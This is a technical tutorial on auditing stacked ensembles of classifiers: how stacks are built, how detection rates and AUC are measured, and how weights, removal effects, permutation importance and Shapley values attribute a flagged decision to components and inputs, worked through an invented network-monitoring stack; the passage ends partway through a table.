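# Auditing a stacked ensemble of classifiers: what its parts have learned and what its detection rate proves

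## How a stacked classifier is built and scored

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as network traffic into attacks and harmless connections, or loan applicants into good and bad risks. It usually computes a score for each case and compares the score with a threshold. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers. In stacking, short for stacked generalization, the ensemble combines them with another model, which is fitted to data. The first-level models are called base classifiers, and the second-level model, which turns their scores into a final score, is called the meta-learner. Together they make up the stack.

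People build stacks because a stack is often more accurate than any of its parts. But every decision passes through two layers of fitted models, so anyone who wants to know why the stack flagged a particular case has to examine both. How hard that is depends a good deal on construction details that seem routine.

### Building the stack

Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, set out the standard procedure:

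1. Split the labelled examples at random into parts of roughly equal size, known as folds. Ten is a common number.
2. Set one fold aside, train every base classifier on the other nine, and use the trained classifiers to score the examples in the fold set aside. Repeat until every fold has had its turn. Each example now has one score from each base classifier, always from a version that never saw the example in training. These scores are the out-of-fold predictions.
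3. Arrange the scores in a table with one row per example and one column per base classifier, add the true labels, and train the meta-learner on it.
4. Discard the classifiers from step 2 and train each base classifier afresh on all the examples.
5. To score a new case, run it through the retrained base classifiers and pass their scores to the meta-learner.

With three base classifiers and ten folds this takes 34 training runs: eleven for each base classifier and one for the meta-learner.

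The meta-learner learned from the scores of classifiers trained on nine tenths of the data, but after step 4 it receives scores from the retrained classifiers that replace them. The two sets usually behave alike, but an auditor should know which models are running. *TRACE* (Borges, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) builds a stack that detects changes in internet routes from latency measurements, and it skips the retraining. It keeps one model per fold and averages the five scores on each test case, so each "base classifier" in TRACE consists of five models.

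The type of output the base classifiers pass to the meta-learner also matters. Ting and Witten stacked a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ten datasets, and tried four algorithms as the meta-learner. Linear regression on class probabilities worked best. It beat the best single base classifier, as chosen by cross-validation, on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. When the same regression received only the predicted classes, it did better on five datasets and worse on two.

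### Why the predictions must be out-of-fold

A classifier's scores on its own training examples make it look more accurate than it is on new examples, and this effect grows with the classifier's flexibility. The meta-learner would therefore learn from misleading scores if the base classifiers were trained once on all the data and then scored those same examples, although this approach takes less computation.

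Suppose one base classifier memorises its training data. It returns the stored label with full confidence for any example it was trained on, but it is right on only 60% of new cases. Another base classifier is right 80% of the time on both training examples and new cases. A meta-learner fitted to their scores on the training examples gives all the weight to the memoriser, which looks perfect on those examples. The stack is then right on 60% of new cases, which is worse than the second classifier alone. In out-of-fold predictions, the memoriser would have been right 60% of the time and the second classifier 80%, so fitting the meta-learner to those would have exposed the difference.

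*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) gives a version of this example in which no model memorises the training set. The first linear model uses the best single input, the second uses the best two, and so on up to all of them. A regression on the training set then combines their predictions. It gives the largest model a weight of 1 and every other model a weight of 0, even if the extra inputs are pure noise, because adding inputs never worsens the fit on the training set.

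This mistake is easy to make in practice. *Ensembles*, part of the user guide to the popular Python library scikit-learn, describes a default that trains the meta-learner on out-of-fold predictions. The library also has a "prefit" option that skips them, and scikit-learn warns that using it carries a "very high risk of overfitting" if the meta-learner is trained on the same data as the base classifiers.

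Out-of-fold predictions only protect against memorisation, though. If a feature predicts the label throughout the dataset for an accidental reason, it also predicts the label in the held-out fold. The meta-learner will then give weight to any base classifier that relies on that feature, and none of the five steps will detect the problem.

### Where stacking came from, and its relatives

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) introduced the method in a version that held out one example at a time. Wolpert also argued that people who combined models were already stacking, but with meta-learners that were "extraordinarily dumb". Picking the model with the lowest cross-validation error amounts to using a meta-learner that can only copy one of its inputs, and plain averaging amounts to using one that ignores its training data.

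In one of Wolpert's experiments, a stacked classifier predicted how an English speaker would pronounce the middle letter in a window of seven. Each of its three base models received a single letter: the one before the middle, the middle one, or the one after. On 2,189 test windows, the base models were right 23%, 69% and 25% of the time, while the stack was right 88% of the time. Combining the best model with two much weaker ones therefore raised accuracy by 19 points. Presumably the weaker models' outputs, though useless as predictions of the middle sound, encoded the neighbouring letters, which the meta-learner could use to resolve ambiguous cases. If so, a component's own accuracy is a poor guide to its contribution, and the meta-learner may use a score for information other than what the score nominally represents.

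Voting and averaging are the methods most similar to stacking. A majority vote picks the class that the most classifiers predict, while averaging, or soft voting, picks the class with the highest mean probability. These methods work well when the classifiers are about equally good, but can do badly when they aren't. On a vowel-recognition dataset, Ting and Witten's three base classifiers had error rates of 2.6%, 22.7% and 51.0%. The majority vote had an error rate of 13.0%, and the stack 2.5%. The stack beat the vote on eight of the ten datasets, six of them by a statistically significant margin.

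Bagging trains one algorithm many times on random resamples of the training data, then votes or averages. Boosting trains models in sequence, gives more weight at each round to the examples that the previous models got wrong, and combines the models by weighted vote. Stacking differs from both in that its combiner learns from the base classifiers' outputs. *Ensembles of Models*, a textbook chapter, instead distinguishes the methods by what they combine, which is versions of one type of model for bagging and boosting, and models of any type for stacking. That describes the usual practice, but Ting and Witten point out that bagged models can serve as base classifiers in a stack too. So can boosted models. In TRACE, all three base classifiers and the meta-learner are boosted collections of decision trees.

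"Blending" has no settled meaning. Some people use it to mean stacking, and others any weighted average of model outputs. Still others, including many competition entrants, mean a stack whose meta-learner is trained on scores from one held-out slice of the data instead of out-of-fold predictions for all of it. *Stacking and Blending*, another textbook chapter, treats the two as distinct procedures. An auditor told that a system is a blend should ask which meaning applies.

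### What the meta-learner sees, and what its weights show

If the meta-learner is linear, anyone can read its weights. In Ting and Witten's stack for the vowel dataset, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a weight between 0.86 and 1.02 for each of the eleven classes and the other two classifiers had weights near zero, so the stack was effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Ting and Witten also tested stacking on an artificial dataset with ten classes. An unconstrained regression gave the decision tree a weight of -0.42 for one class, so the more confident the tree was in that class, the lower the stack scored it. When they barred negative weights, the tree's weight became 0. The error rates of the two stacks were 31.4% and 31.3%. Two meta-learners can be equally accurate even if only one of them uses a given component, so the weights describe one fitted meta-learner and aren't a general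 ranking of the components.

Some meta-learners also receive original inputs. Wolpert suggested this for cases where the base classifiers give identical scores to examples with different correct answers. *Introduction to stacked generalization*, the guide to a software library named wolpert after him, calls a version of this "restacking". TRACE does it on a large scale. Its meta-learner receives the three base scores, statistics on how far they agree, selected measurements such as mean latency, and products of scores and measurements. Latency can then affect the decision both through the base classifiers and directly, so an audit that examines only the base scores will miss the direct effect.

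### Measuring performance

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 connections, of which 20 are attacks, and flags 18 of the attacks and 49 of the 980 harmless connections.

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, here 949 out of 1,000, or 94.9%. A detector that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because 980 of the 1,000 cases are harmless.

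Such lopsided data are common, and an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the mix of classes behind it. In TRACE's training set, 98.15% of the measurements show no route change. A dummy model that never detects a route change would score about 0.98 on data with that mix, but Borges and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.5 for such a model and 0.895 for TRACE. Their figures must therefore come from an evaluation that balanced or reweighted the classes.

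All three measures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless cases score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

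Cross-entropy loss measures how well the scores work as probabilities. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, averaged over all cases. Lower is better, and confident errors raise the loss sharply. For example, if the model gives a connection a 0.9 probability of being an attack, the loss for that case is 0.11 if it is an attack and 2.30 if it isn't.

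### A stack of three classifiers

All of these measures compare the stack's outputs with labels, so they don't depend on how the stack arrived at those outputs. A small invented stack shows this.

The stack monitors network traffic. Classifier A reads traffic behaviour, such as packet sizes and connection counts, together with a timestamp. Classifier B reads only the timestamp. Classifier C reads only behaviour. Each produces a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier attacks. With a, b and c standing for the three scores, the meta-learner computes

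z = -4 + 3a + 3b + 2c

and flags the case when z is above 0.

| | a | b | c | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | -2.4 | not flagged |
| Case to be explained | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | flagged |

A majority vote would also have flagged the second case, because two of the three scores are above one half. Averaging the scores would have flagged it too, since the average is 0.63.

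If the flagged case really is an attack, it counts towards the detection rate like any other hit. But B can only have used the timestamp, which works well enough if whoever collected the data happened to record the attacks on particular afternoons. C used only behaviour, and scored the case lower than an ordinary one. A's 0.9 could come from a pattern in the behaviour that C didn't detect, or from the same timestamp rule as B's. We can't tell which from the meta-learner's formula, because A and B have the same weight and, on this case, the same score.

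Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste (2025), in *XStacking*, attribute this sort of difficulty to the "nested black-box structure" of stacks. They address it by training the meta-learner on Shapley values, which divide each base classifier's output among its inputs. An auditor of an ordinary stack has to examine it from the outside, asking which component drove the decision in the flagged case and what that component had learned.

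## What it means for one component to drive a decision

There are at least five ways to work out which component drove the flagged decision in the invented network monitor. They measure different things, and people often report one as though it were another.

### Five measures, worked on the flagged case

A component's weight is the number by which a linear meta-learner multiplies its score. In the formula

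z = w₀ + w_A·a + w_B·b + w_C·c

the weights of A, B and C are 3, 3 and 2. They are the same for every case, so they can't explain why the stack flagged one case and let another through. They also depend on units. If C reported its scores on a scale from 0 to 100, an identical meta-learner would give it a weight of 0.02.

A component's contribution to one score takes the case into account:

contribution = weight × (score on this case − score on the baseline)

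The baseline is whatever case the auditor compares against. With the ordinary case as the baseline, where all three scores are 0.2, A contributes 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, B contributes 2.1 and C contributes 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2. These sum to 4.0, the change in z from −2.4 to 1.6.

With a baseline of all zeros, the contributions would be 2.7, 2.7 and 0.2, and C would appear to have pushed towards the flag. Both answers are right, because C's 0.1 is above zero but below its ordinary level. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It explains a neural network's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex contributed most to the estimate. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer contributed, his age mattered less and his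 physical activity mattered much more. The paper's method can also trace contributions through a meta-learner to the original inputs.

The removal effect is the difference that taking a component away makes:

removal effect of k = f(all components) − f(all components except k)

Here f can be the score z or the final decision. If removing a component means resetting its score to the ordinary 0.2, then removing either A or B lowers z to −0.5 and the flag disappears, while removing C raises z to 1.8 and the flag stays. When the meta-learner is linear, the effects on z are the same as the contributions. But the effects on the decision add up to two flags instead of one, because A and B each get credit for the whole flag.

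Permutation importance concerns a whole dataset. The auditor shuffles one component's scores across the cases and measures how much worse the stack does. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the formula, which they trace to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests:

importance of k = Σ [L(y, f(scores with k's shuffled)) − L(y, f(scores))]

The sum runs over all cases, y is the true label, and L is the loss, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. Suppose the dataset contained only the ordinary case, which is harmless, and the flagged case, which is an attack. Shuffling two values swaps them half the time. Swapping A's scores makes the stack miss the attack, so A's average importance is 0.5. B's is also 0.5, and C's is 0.

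Hooker and Mentch also prove a formula for this measure when a linear regression is evaluated by squared error on the data it was fitted to. A component's expected importance is twice its squared weight times the sum of its scores' squared deviations from their mean. A component with a weight of 2 therefore has a higher expected importance than one with a weight of 3 if its scores have twice the standard deviation, because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1. A component whose score rarely changes has almost no permutation importance, even if its weight is large and its score decided the case being examined.

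The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Suppose that the components join one at a time, in random order. Each gets credit for the change it makes on joining, averaged over all the orders:

φ_k = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of components, S runs over the coalitions (groups of components) that don't include k, and v(S) is what coalition S achieves. For the flagged case, let v(S) be 1 if the stack flags the case when the components in S have their actual scores and the others have the ordinary score of 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

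| Components with their actual scores | z | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| none | -2.4 | no |
| A | -0.3 | no |
| B | -0.3 | no |
| C | -2.6 | no |
| A and B | 1.8 | yes |
| A and C | -0.5 | no |
| B and C | -0.5 | no |
| A, B and C | 1.6 | yes |

Only the coalitions with both A and B raise the flag, so whichever of the two joins later gets the credit. Each joins later in three of the six orders. The Shapley values of A, B and C are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which add up to 1, the value of the flag being explained. If v(S) were z instead of the decision, the Shapley values would equal the contributions, 2.1, 2.1 and −0.2. So "the Shapley value of C" means little unless the auditor states what v(S) measures.

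### Components that duplicate each other

Now suppose that A and B always give the same score, perhaps because A, too, has learned nothing but the timestamp. Then 3a + 3b, 6a and 6b are equal in every case, so three meta-learners that give A and B weights of (3, 3), (6, 0) and (0, 6) produce identical outputs. Testing them on more real traffic won't distinguish them. Incidental details of the fitting procedure determine which one the developer gets.

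The weights therefore can't show which component drove the decision. The effect of removing a component varies just as widely, since resetting A alone takes z to −0.5, −2.6 or 1.6, depending on the weights. The three formulas give different results only when A and B disagree, which never happens. The safe conclusion is that A and B together contributed 4.2, which holds under all three sets of weights.

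Something close to this happened in an experiment that Mohammad and Meherab (2026) describe in *Regularized Meta-Learning for Improved Generalization*. They stacked dozens of models that predict exam scores, removed eight near-duplicates, and fitted several linear meta-learners to what remained. One used ridge regression, which shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. Another used lasso regression, which tends to drop inputs altogether, and it set 68% of its weights to zero. Their typical errors, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 8.583 and 8.584. A reader of the lasso weights would conclude that most of the inputs were useless, while a reader of the ridge weights would not. (The paper gives the original number of models as 72 in one place and 45 in another, so its figures need some caution.)

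Exact duplicates are rare, but base classifiers usually have correlated scores because they all predict the same label. Garouani and colleagues point out that highly correlated base models give the meta-learner little additional information. Correlation also makes permutation importance less reliable, because shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates combinations that don't occur in reality. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model with both sex and pregnancy status as inputs would have to make predictions for pregnant men.

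They tested the effect on simulated data with ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated. With random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above three inputs that had the same true effect, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. With linear models, the ranking stayed correct. The flexible models went wrong because they had to extrapolate to combinations far from their training data. An auditor can therefore shuffle the scores going into a linear meta-learner with some confidence, but should be wary of shuffling those going into a meta-learner made of decision trees, such as the one in TRACE.

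One alternative that Hooker and Mentch recommend is to remove the input and retrain the model. This avoids the impossible combinations, but it tests whether a retrained model needs the input, rather than whether the existing model relies on it. If A and B are duplicates, a meta-learner retrained without one of them performs just as well as before, though removing both might make it much worse.

### When either component would have sufficed

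Removal can also fail without any duplication in the data. Suppose the only change to the invented formula is that its constant is −2 instead of −4. The ordinary case now has a z of −0.4 and still gets no flag, while the flagged case has a z of 3.6. Resetting either A or B alone lowers the flagged case's z to 1.5, and the flag stays. Single removals would therefore suggest that no component affected the decision, yet resetting A and B together lowers z to −0.6 and removes the flag.

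The Shapley values avoid this mistake. Whichever of A and B joins first now raises the flag, so each gets credit in half the orders, and the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But the original stack, where both components were necessary, has the same values, so the Shapley value can't distinguish "A and B" from "A or B". To see the difference, the auditor can add A alone to the ordinary case, which raises the flag in the second stack but not in the first. With three components, the easiest approach is to look at all eight coalitions, because a single number per component loses some of that information.

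### Meta-learners that treat components differently from case to case

A single weight describes a component only if the meta-learner gives it the same weight in every case. Some meta-learners are designed to vary the weights. *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking* (2009) deals with systems that recommend products, where one model may be more reliable for users who have rated many products and another for users who have rated few. It therefore lets each model's weight vary from user to user, depending on features such as the number of products rated.

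Other meta-learners use a component only in some cases. Suppose the meta-learner outputs the average of a and b if they are within 0.3 of each other, outputs c otherwise, and flags anything above 0.5. On the flagged case, A and B agree, so the output is 0.9 and resetting C changes nothing. But resetting A to 0.2 makes A and B disagree, so the meta-learner outputs C's score of 0.1 and no longer flags the case. If C's score had been 0.8, the flag would have stayed. The removal effect of A therefore depends on C's score, even though the meta-learner did not use that score on the actual case.

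The Shapley value has the same problem. If the game's value function is the output score, C's Shapley value is about −0.03, only because of hypothetical cases in which A and B disagree. C's permutation importance, which is measured over a dataset, depends on how often A and B disagree. It could be close to zero in a test set where they nearly always agree, even though C alone determines the result in all the difficult cases.

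### Ensemble games

In *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021) worked out this kind of calculation for ensembles that vote. Their ensemble averages the probabilities from m classifiers and compares the average with a cutoff γ. For each labelled case, they define a game in which every classifier casts a vote equal to the probability it gave to the correct label, divided by m. A coalition wins if its votes add up to at least γ. A classifier's Shapley value is the probability that its vote takes the total from below γ to at least γ when the classifiers join in random order.

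If the ensemble gets the case wrong, the full set of classifiers loses this game, so there is no win to divide among them. Rozemberczki and Sarkar therefore define a dual game for errors, in which each classifier's vote is the probability it gave to the wrong label, again divided by m, and the cutoff is 1 − γ.

In the running example, with plain averaging and a cutoff of 0.5, the three votes for the correct label are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.03 if the flagged case is an attack. A and B reach the cutoff together but no classifier reaches it alone, so the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the traffic is harmless, the flag is an error. The dual game has the same votes and the same cutoff, so A and B each get half the blame.

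The number of orders grows factorially, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Rozemberczki and Sarkar's algorithm, Troupe, avoids listing the orders. For each classifier and each coalition size, it treats the coalition's average vote as normally distributed and calculates the probability that the coalition falls short of the cutoff by less than the classifier's own vote. It combines these probabilities across sizes, then averages the results over the dataset, separately for correct decisions and errors. Its running time grows with the number of cases times the square of the number of classifiers.

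The theoretical guarantee is weak for small ensembles. With m classifiers, the error for one case is at most √(8/(πm)). For nine classifiers this bound is 0.53, while the average Shapley value is only 0.11. Another theorem shows that the average error over many cases gets close to its expected value, but that value may not be zero.

In practice Troupe did much better than that. Rozemberczki and Sarkar tested it on nine classifiers and three datasets of about 1,000 social-network graphs each. Its estimates differed from the exact values by 0.2% to 8.2%. It was more accurate than an estimate from 1,000 random orders in 25 of the 27 comparisons.

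They then built smaller random forests by adding trees in order of Shapley value, and on two of the three datasets these outperformed forests built with other selection methods. In an ensemble of 1,000 neural networks, the larger networks had higher values in both the game for correct decisions and the dual game for errors. When they mixed random noise into the outputs of ten trees in a forest of 20, the values of those ten dropped considerably, even with little noise.

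Rozemberczki and Sarkar describe the noisy trees as adversarial, which seems too strong. Noise makes a classifier worse at predicting the label, and the game assigns higher values to classifiers that predict it better. A classifier that predicts the label well from the timestamp would therefore get a high value.

### From votes to a trained meta-learner

A voting ensemble can run with any subset of its members, but a trained meta-learner needs a score from every component, so testing it without component A requires choosing a replacement for A's score. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove an input, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. All the measures above except the weight fit this scheme. Permutation importance, for instance, replaces an input's values with values from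 other cases, measures the loss over a dataset, and removes one input at a time.

For a stack, the choice of how to remove a component matters most. The auditor can reset the component's score to a fixed value, as in the running example, or average over scores drawn from the dataset. Both methods describe the meta-learner that is in use. Alternatively, the auditor can fit a separate meta-learner for each coalition, which shows whether the other components could have supplied the same information. The base classifiers don't need retraining for this. To remove one, the auditor deletes its column from the table of out-of-fold predictions and refits the meta-learner.

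Covert and colleagues favour averaging instead over only the values that are plausible given the inputs that remain. If A and B always agree, B's score reveals A's, so removing A alone changes nothing. The Shapley values of A and B are then equal whether the weights are (3, 3), (6, 0) or (0, 6). That makes sense if stacks with identical outputs should get identical explanations. But with weights of (6, 0), B gets half the credit even though the formula multiplies its score by zero, which doesn't help an engineer who wants to know what would happen if B broke.

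The ensemble game assumes that every vote is at least zero, so adding a classifier can never cancel a decision. Trained meta-learners also break this assumption when they give a component a negative weight, as with the decision tree in one of Ting and Witten's stacks. A high score from that component can cancel a decision that the other classifiers would have produced. Its Shapley value can therefore be negative, so the value is no longer the probability that the component casts the deciding vote.

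Troupe's shortcut relies on adding up votes. A linear meta-learner adds up contributions instead, and in the running example they must total more than 2.4 to raise the flag. A meta-learner made of trees has no such sum, so the auditor has to run all the coalitions or a sample of them. There are 8 coalitions for three components, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

### Later work on valuing components

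Most later work on valuing components has stayed with simple averages. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, compared single removal with a version of the Shapley value for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. They measured accuracy and left the empty coalition out of the formula, because an ensemble with no members makes no forecast to score. Over 109 weeks, the two measures mostly ranked the ten models similarly, but three models had a positive Shapley-type value and a negative removal effect. On average, each of these three improved the smaller ensembles it joined but made the ensemble of the other nine worse.

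They also found, as Wolpert had, that a weak component can matter a lot. In one forecast of deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending December 25, 2021, the least accurate of nine models was the most important. It predicted far too many deaths, but the others all predicted too few, so including it brought the average closer to the actual number.

*modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) implements these measures in a software package and adds a choice of how to weight the coalitions. Users can weight all coalitions equally or use Shapley weights, which give each size of coalition the same total weight. With ten models, the coalition of all nine others counts for 11% of a model's score under Shapley weighting and 0.2% under equal weighting. Equal weighting favours models that help medium-sized coalitions, because there are more coalitions of those sizes. Coalitions of four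 or five models make up 49% of the score under equal weighting and 22% under Shapley weighting. The package handles averages, medians and pooled probability distributions, but not trained meta-learners.

Two other recent papers use the same formula for different purposes. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) explains why a bank's forecast of its credit losses missed. The forecast combines models of how often borrowers default, how much the bank loses when they do, and how early they repay. The baseline uses the true figures, and adding a component means replacing its true figure with its estimate. The Shapley values therefore divide up the forecast's error instead of its distance from an ordinary case. *CoGameReg* (2026), a method for predicting the properties of underground reservoirs from seismic data, calculates Shapley values for its regression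 models and uses them to set the ensemble's initial weights. This design decision turns one of the five measures into another, but it doesn't make the two equivalent in a stack that somebody else has fitted.

None of this distinguishes A from B in the flagged case, because any measure that treats their outputs as interchangeable numbers must give them equal credit. To find out whether A relied on the timestamp, as B did, an auditor has to look at the inputs behind A's output of 0.9.

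## Tracing a stack's decision back to its inputs

Classifier A uses both traffic behaviour and the timestamp. To find out which of them produced its score of 0.9 for the flagged case, an auditor can swap the timestamps of the flagged and ordinary cases and run A on the two mixtures. Suppose A gives 0.3 to the flagged behaviour with the ordinary timestamp, and 0.8 to the ordinary behaviour with the flagged timestamp. Switching from ordinary to flagged behaviour then raises A's score by 0.1 with either timestamp, and switching the timestamp raises it by 0.6 with either behaviour. So most of the 0.7 rise from the ordinary case to the flagged one came from the timestamp.

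Running the whole stack on the same mixtures gives these results:

| Behaviour | Timestamp | a | b | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | -2.4 |
| flagged case | ordinary | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | -2.3 |
| ordinary | flagged case | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| flagged case | flagged case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The timestamp alone raises the flag, while behaviour alone barely changes z. Dividing z between the two gives Shapley values of 3.9 for the timestamp and 0.1 for behaviour.

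This took only four runs because the example treats all the behaviour measurements as one input. With twenty separate inputs, running every combination would be impractical, so auditors of real stacks need methods that require less computing. These methods differ in how much computing and what access they require.

| Route | Access needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the whole stack as one black box | Permission to run the full stack on invented cases | Often thousands of runs of the stack per case |
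| Average the base classifiers' attributions | The base classifiers and their performance figures | One attribution per base classifier |
| Pass attributions backwards | An attribution for each model, using the same baselines | One attribution per model and baseline |
| Build attributions into the stack | Control over how the stack is trained | One attribution per base classifier for every case, in training and in use |

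### The whole stack as one black box

A black-box method changes the inputs and records only the final output. Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values this way. The auditor starts from a baseline case and switches the inputs one at a time, in random order, to their values in the case being explained, running the stack after each switch. The auditor repeats this with other orders and baselines, then averages the changes in output that each input's switch caused.

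Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to Shapley values for a model's inputs. They also introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates all the values together:

1. Choose a set of coalitions of inputs.
2. For each coalition, build cases in which its members have their actual values and the other inputs have values from background examples. Run the model on these cases and average the outputs.
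3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the averages from which inputs were in the coalition. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The regression gives each coalition of s out of M inputs the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four inputs, the weight is 0.25 for coalitions of one or three and 0.125 for coalitions of two. For the empty and full coalitions it is infinite, which forces the attributions to add up to the change in output. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights a regression on all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values. With a sample of coalitions it gives estimates, but they found that it needs fewer runs of the model than permutation sampling for similar accuracy.

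Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already proposed a similar procedure, called LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It switches off random subsets of a case's features, such as words in a document or patches of an image, and runs the classifier on each altered case. It weights each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered case and the original, and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. It then selects a few features and uses them to fit a linear model to the weighted results. The linear model's coefficients describe how the classifier behaves near that case.

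The time needed to explain a prediction depends mainly on how long the model takes to run. With 5,000 altered cases, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, no linear model will describe it well there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the linear model's fit on the altered cases and reporting it with the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so its coefficients may not add up to the change in output, and LIME and Shapley values can rank the same inputs differently.

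In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used the black-box route on a stack that predicts loan defaults from 17 inputs, with five base classifiers and a small neural network as the meta-learner. They wrapped the whole stack in one function and ran permutation sampling on 100 applications, with 200 background examples. They point out that attributions from a single base classifier "would describe a model that is not the one making the decision".

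In their set-up, one pass through 17 inputs with 200 baselines takes about 3,400 runs of the stack for a single application. Each run can involve 25 trained models, because the stack averages five versions of each base classifier, one per fold.

Black-box attributions describe the function that makes the decision, whatever is inside it, but they don't show which component an input acted through. In the running example, the auditor would learn that the timestamp contributed 3.9, but not that both A and B had relied on it. The auditor also needs to run every model in the stack, which may be impossible if different companies own them.

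### Averaging the base classifiers' attributions

A weighted sum of the base classifiers' attributions is exact if the meta-learner is linear and the sum uses the meta-learner's weights. In the running example, the timestamp's attribution is 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0 = 3.9. If the meta-learner is a logistic regression, the sum is exact for the log-odds, which are linear in the base scores, but not for the probability.

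Some software uses other weights. *Package {shapley}*, the CRAN manual for an add-on to the statistical language R, describes a "weighted mean SHAP" for stacks and other collections of models. For each base classifier, the software adds up the absolute Shapley values of each input over a dataset and converts them to shares of the total. It then averages the shares across the classifiers, weighting each classifier by a performance measure such as AUC. None of these steps uses the meta-learner's formula.

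Applying the same steps to the flagged case alone overstates behaviour's contribution. Behaviour has 14% of A's attribution, none of B's and all of C's, so its average share is 38% if the three classifiers perform equally well. In the stack, it contributed 0.1 out of 4.0, or 2.5%. This happens partly because C counts as much as the others, although its score hardly moved. Taking absolute values also prevents behaviour's negative effect through C from offsetting its positive effect through A.

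Better weights would fix this for a linear meta-learner, but a non-linear one may effectively use different weights in different cases. Take again the meta-learner that outputs the average of a and b if they are within 0.3 of each other, outputs c otherwise, and flags anything above 0.5. Suppose a new case has ordinary behaviour and an unusual timestamp, which raises a from 0.2 to 0.5 and b from 0.2 to 0.9. C doesn't use the timestamp, so c stays at 0.2. Since a and b are 0.4 apart, the stack outputs 0.2, as it would with an ordinary timestamp, and doesn't flag the case.

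With equal performance weights, however, the timestamp's average attribution is (0.3 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.33, even if the auditor keeps the signs. Added to the ordinary output of 0.2, this gives 0.53, which is above the threshold. The calculation accurately describes a model that averages its three scores and flags the case because of its timestamp, but a different model made the decision.

Averages of this kind can still show which inputs tend to matter across a collection of models trained for the same task. That might be useful to someone deciding what to measure, but an auditor explaining a particular flag needs to include the meta-learner in the calculation.

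### Passing attributions backwards

An auditor can also explain the two levels separately. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (Nikolaidis, Sachpekidis and colleagues, 2026) does this for a stack of five video networks that examines heart ultrasounds for an aortic valve with two flaps instead of three. The paper uses Shapley values to measure how much each network influenced the meta-learner over the dataset, and heat maps to show which parts of the image influenced each network. But a heat map doesn't divide a network's score among the parts of the image, so the two sets of results can't show how much one part contributed to the final score.

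Chen and colleagues' generalised rescale rule connects the explanations for each level of the stack. It extends a rule from DeepLIFT, which explains neural networks layer by layer, to any series of models. The auditor first divides the change in the final output among the base classifiers, then divides each classifier's credit among its inputs in proportion to their effects on that classifier's score.

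For a series of k layers, let h_i be layer i and f_i the combined output of the first i layers. Let x be the case being explained and x′ the baseline. The rule starts at the last layer and works backwards:

ψ_k = φ(h_k)

ψ_i = φ(h_i) × [ψ_{i+1} ⊘ (f_i(x) − f_i(x′))], for i = k − 1, …, 1

Here φ(h_i) is a table of attributions for layer i alone, with a row for each of its inputs and a column for each of its outputs. The symbol ⊘ means element-by-element division, with 0 wherever the divisor is 0. The division turns each output's credit into credit per unit of change from the baseline, and the multiplication shares that credit among the layer's inputs. The final result, ψ_1, gives the attributions of the original inputs.

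In a stack, k is 2. Layer 1 contains all the base classifiers, and layer 2 is the meta-learner. If the meta-learner also reads some original inputs directly, as in TRACE, layer 1 can pass them on unchanged. For the flagged case, with the ordinary case as the baseline, the calculation is:

| Classifier | Contribution to z | Change in score | Credit per unit | To behaviour | To timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
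| A | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
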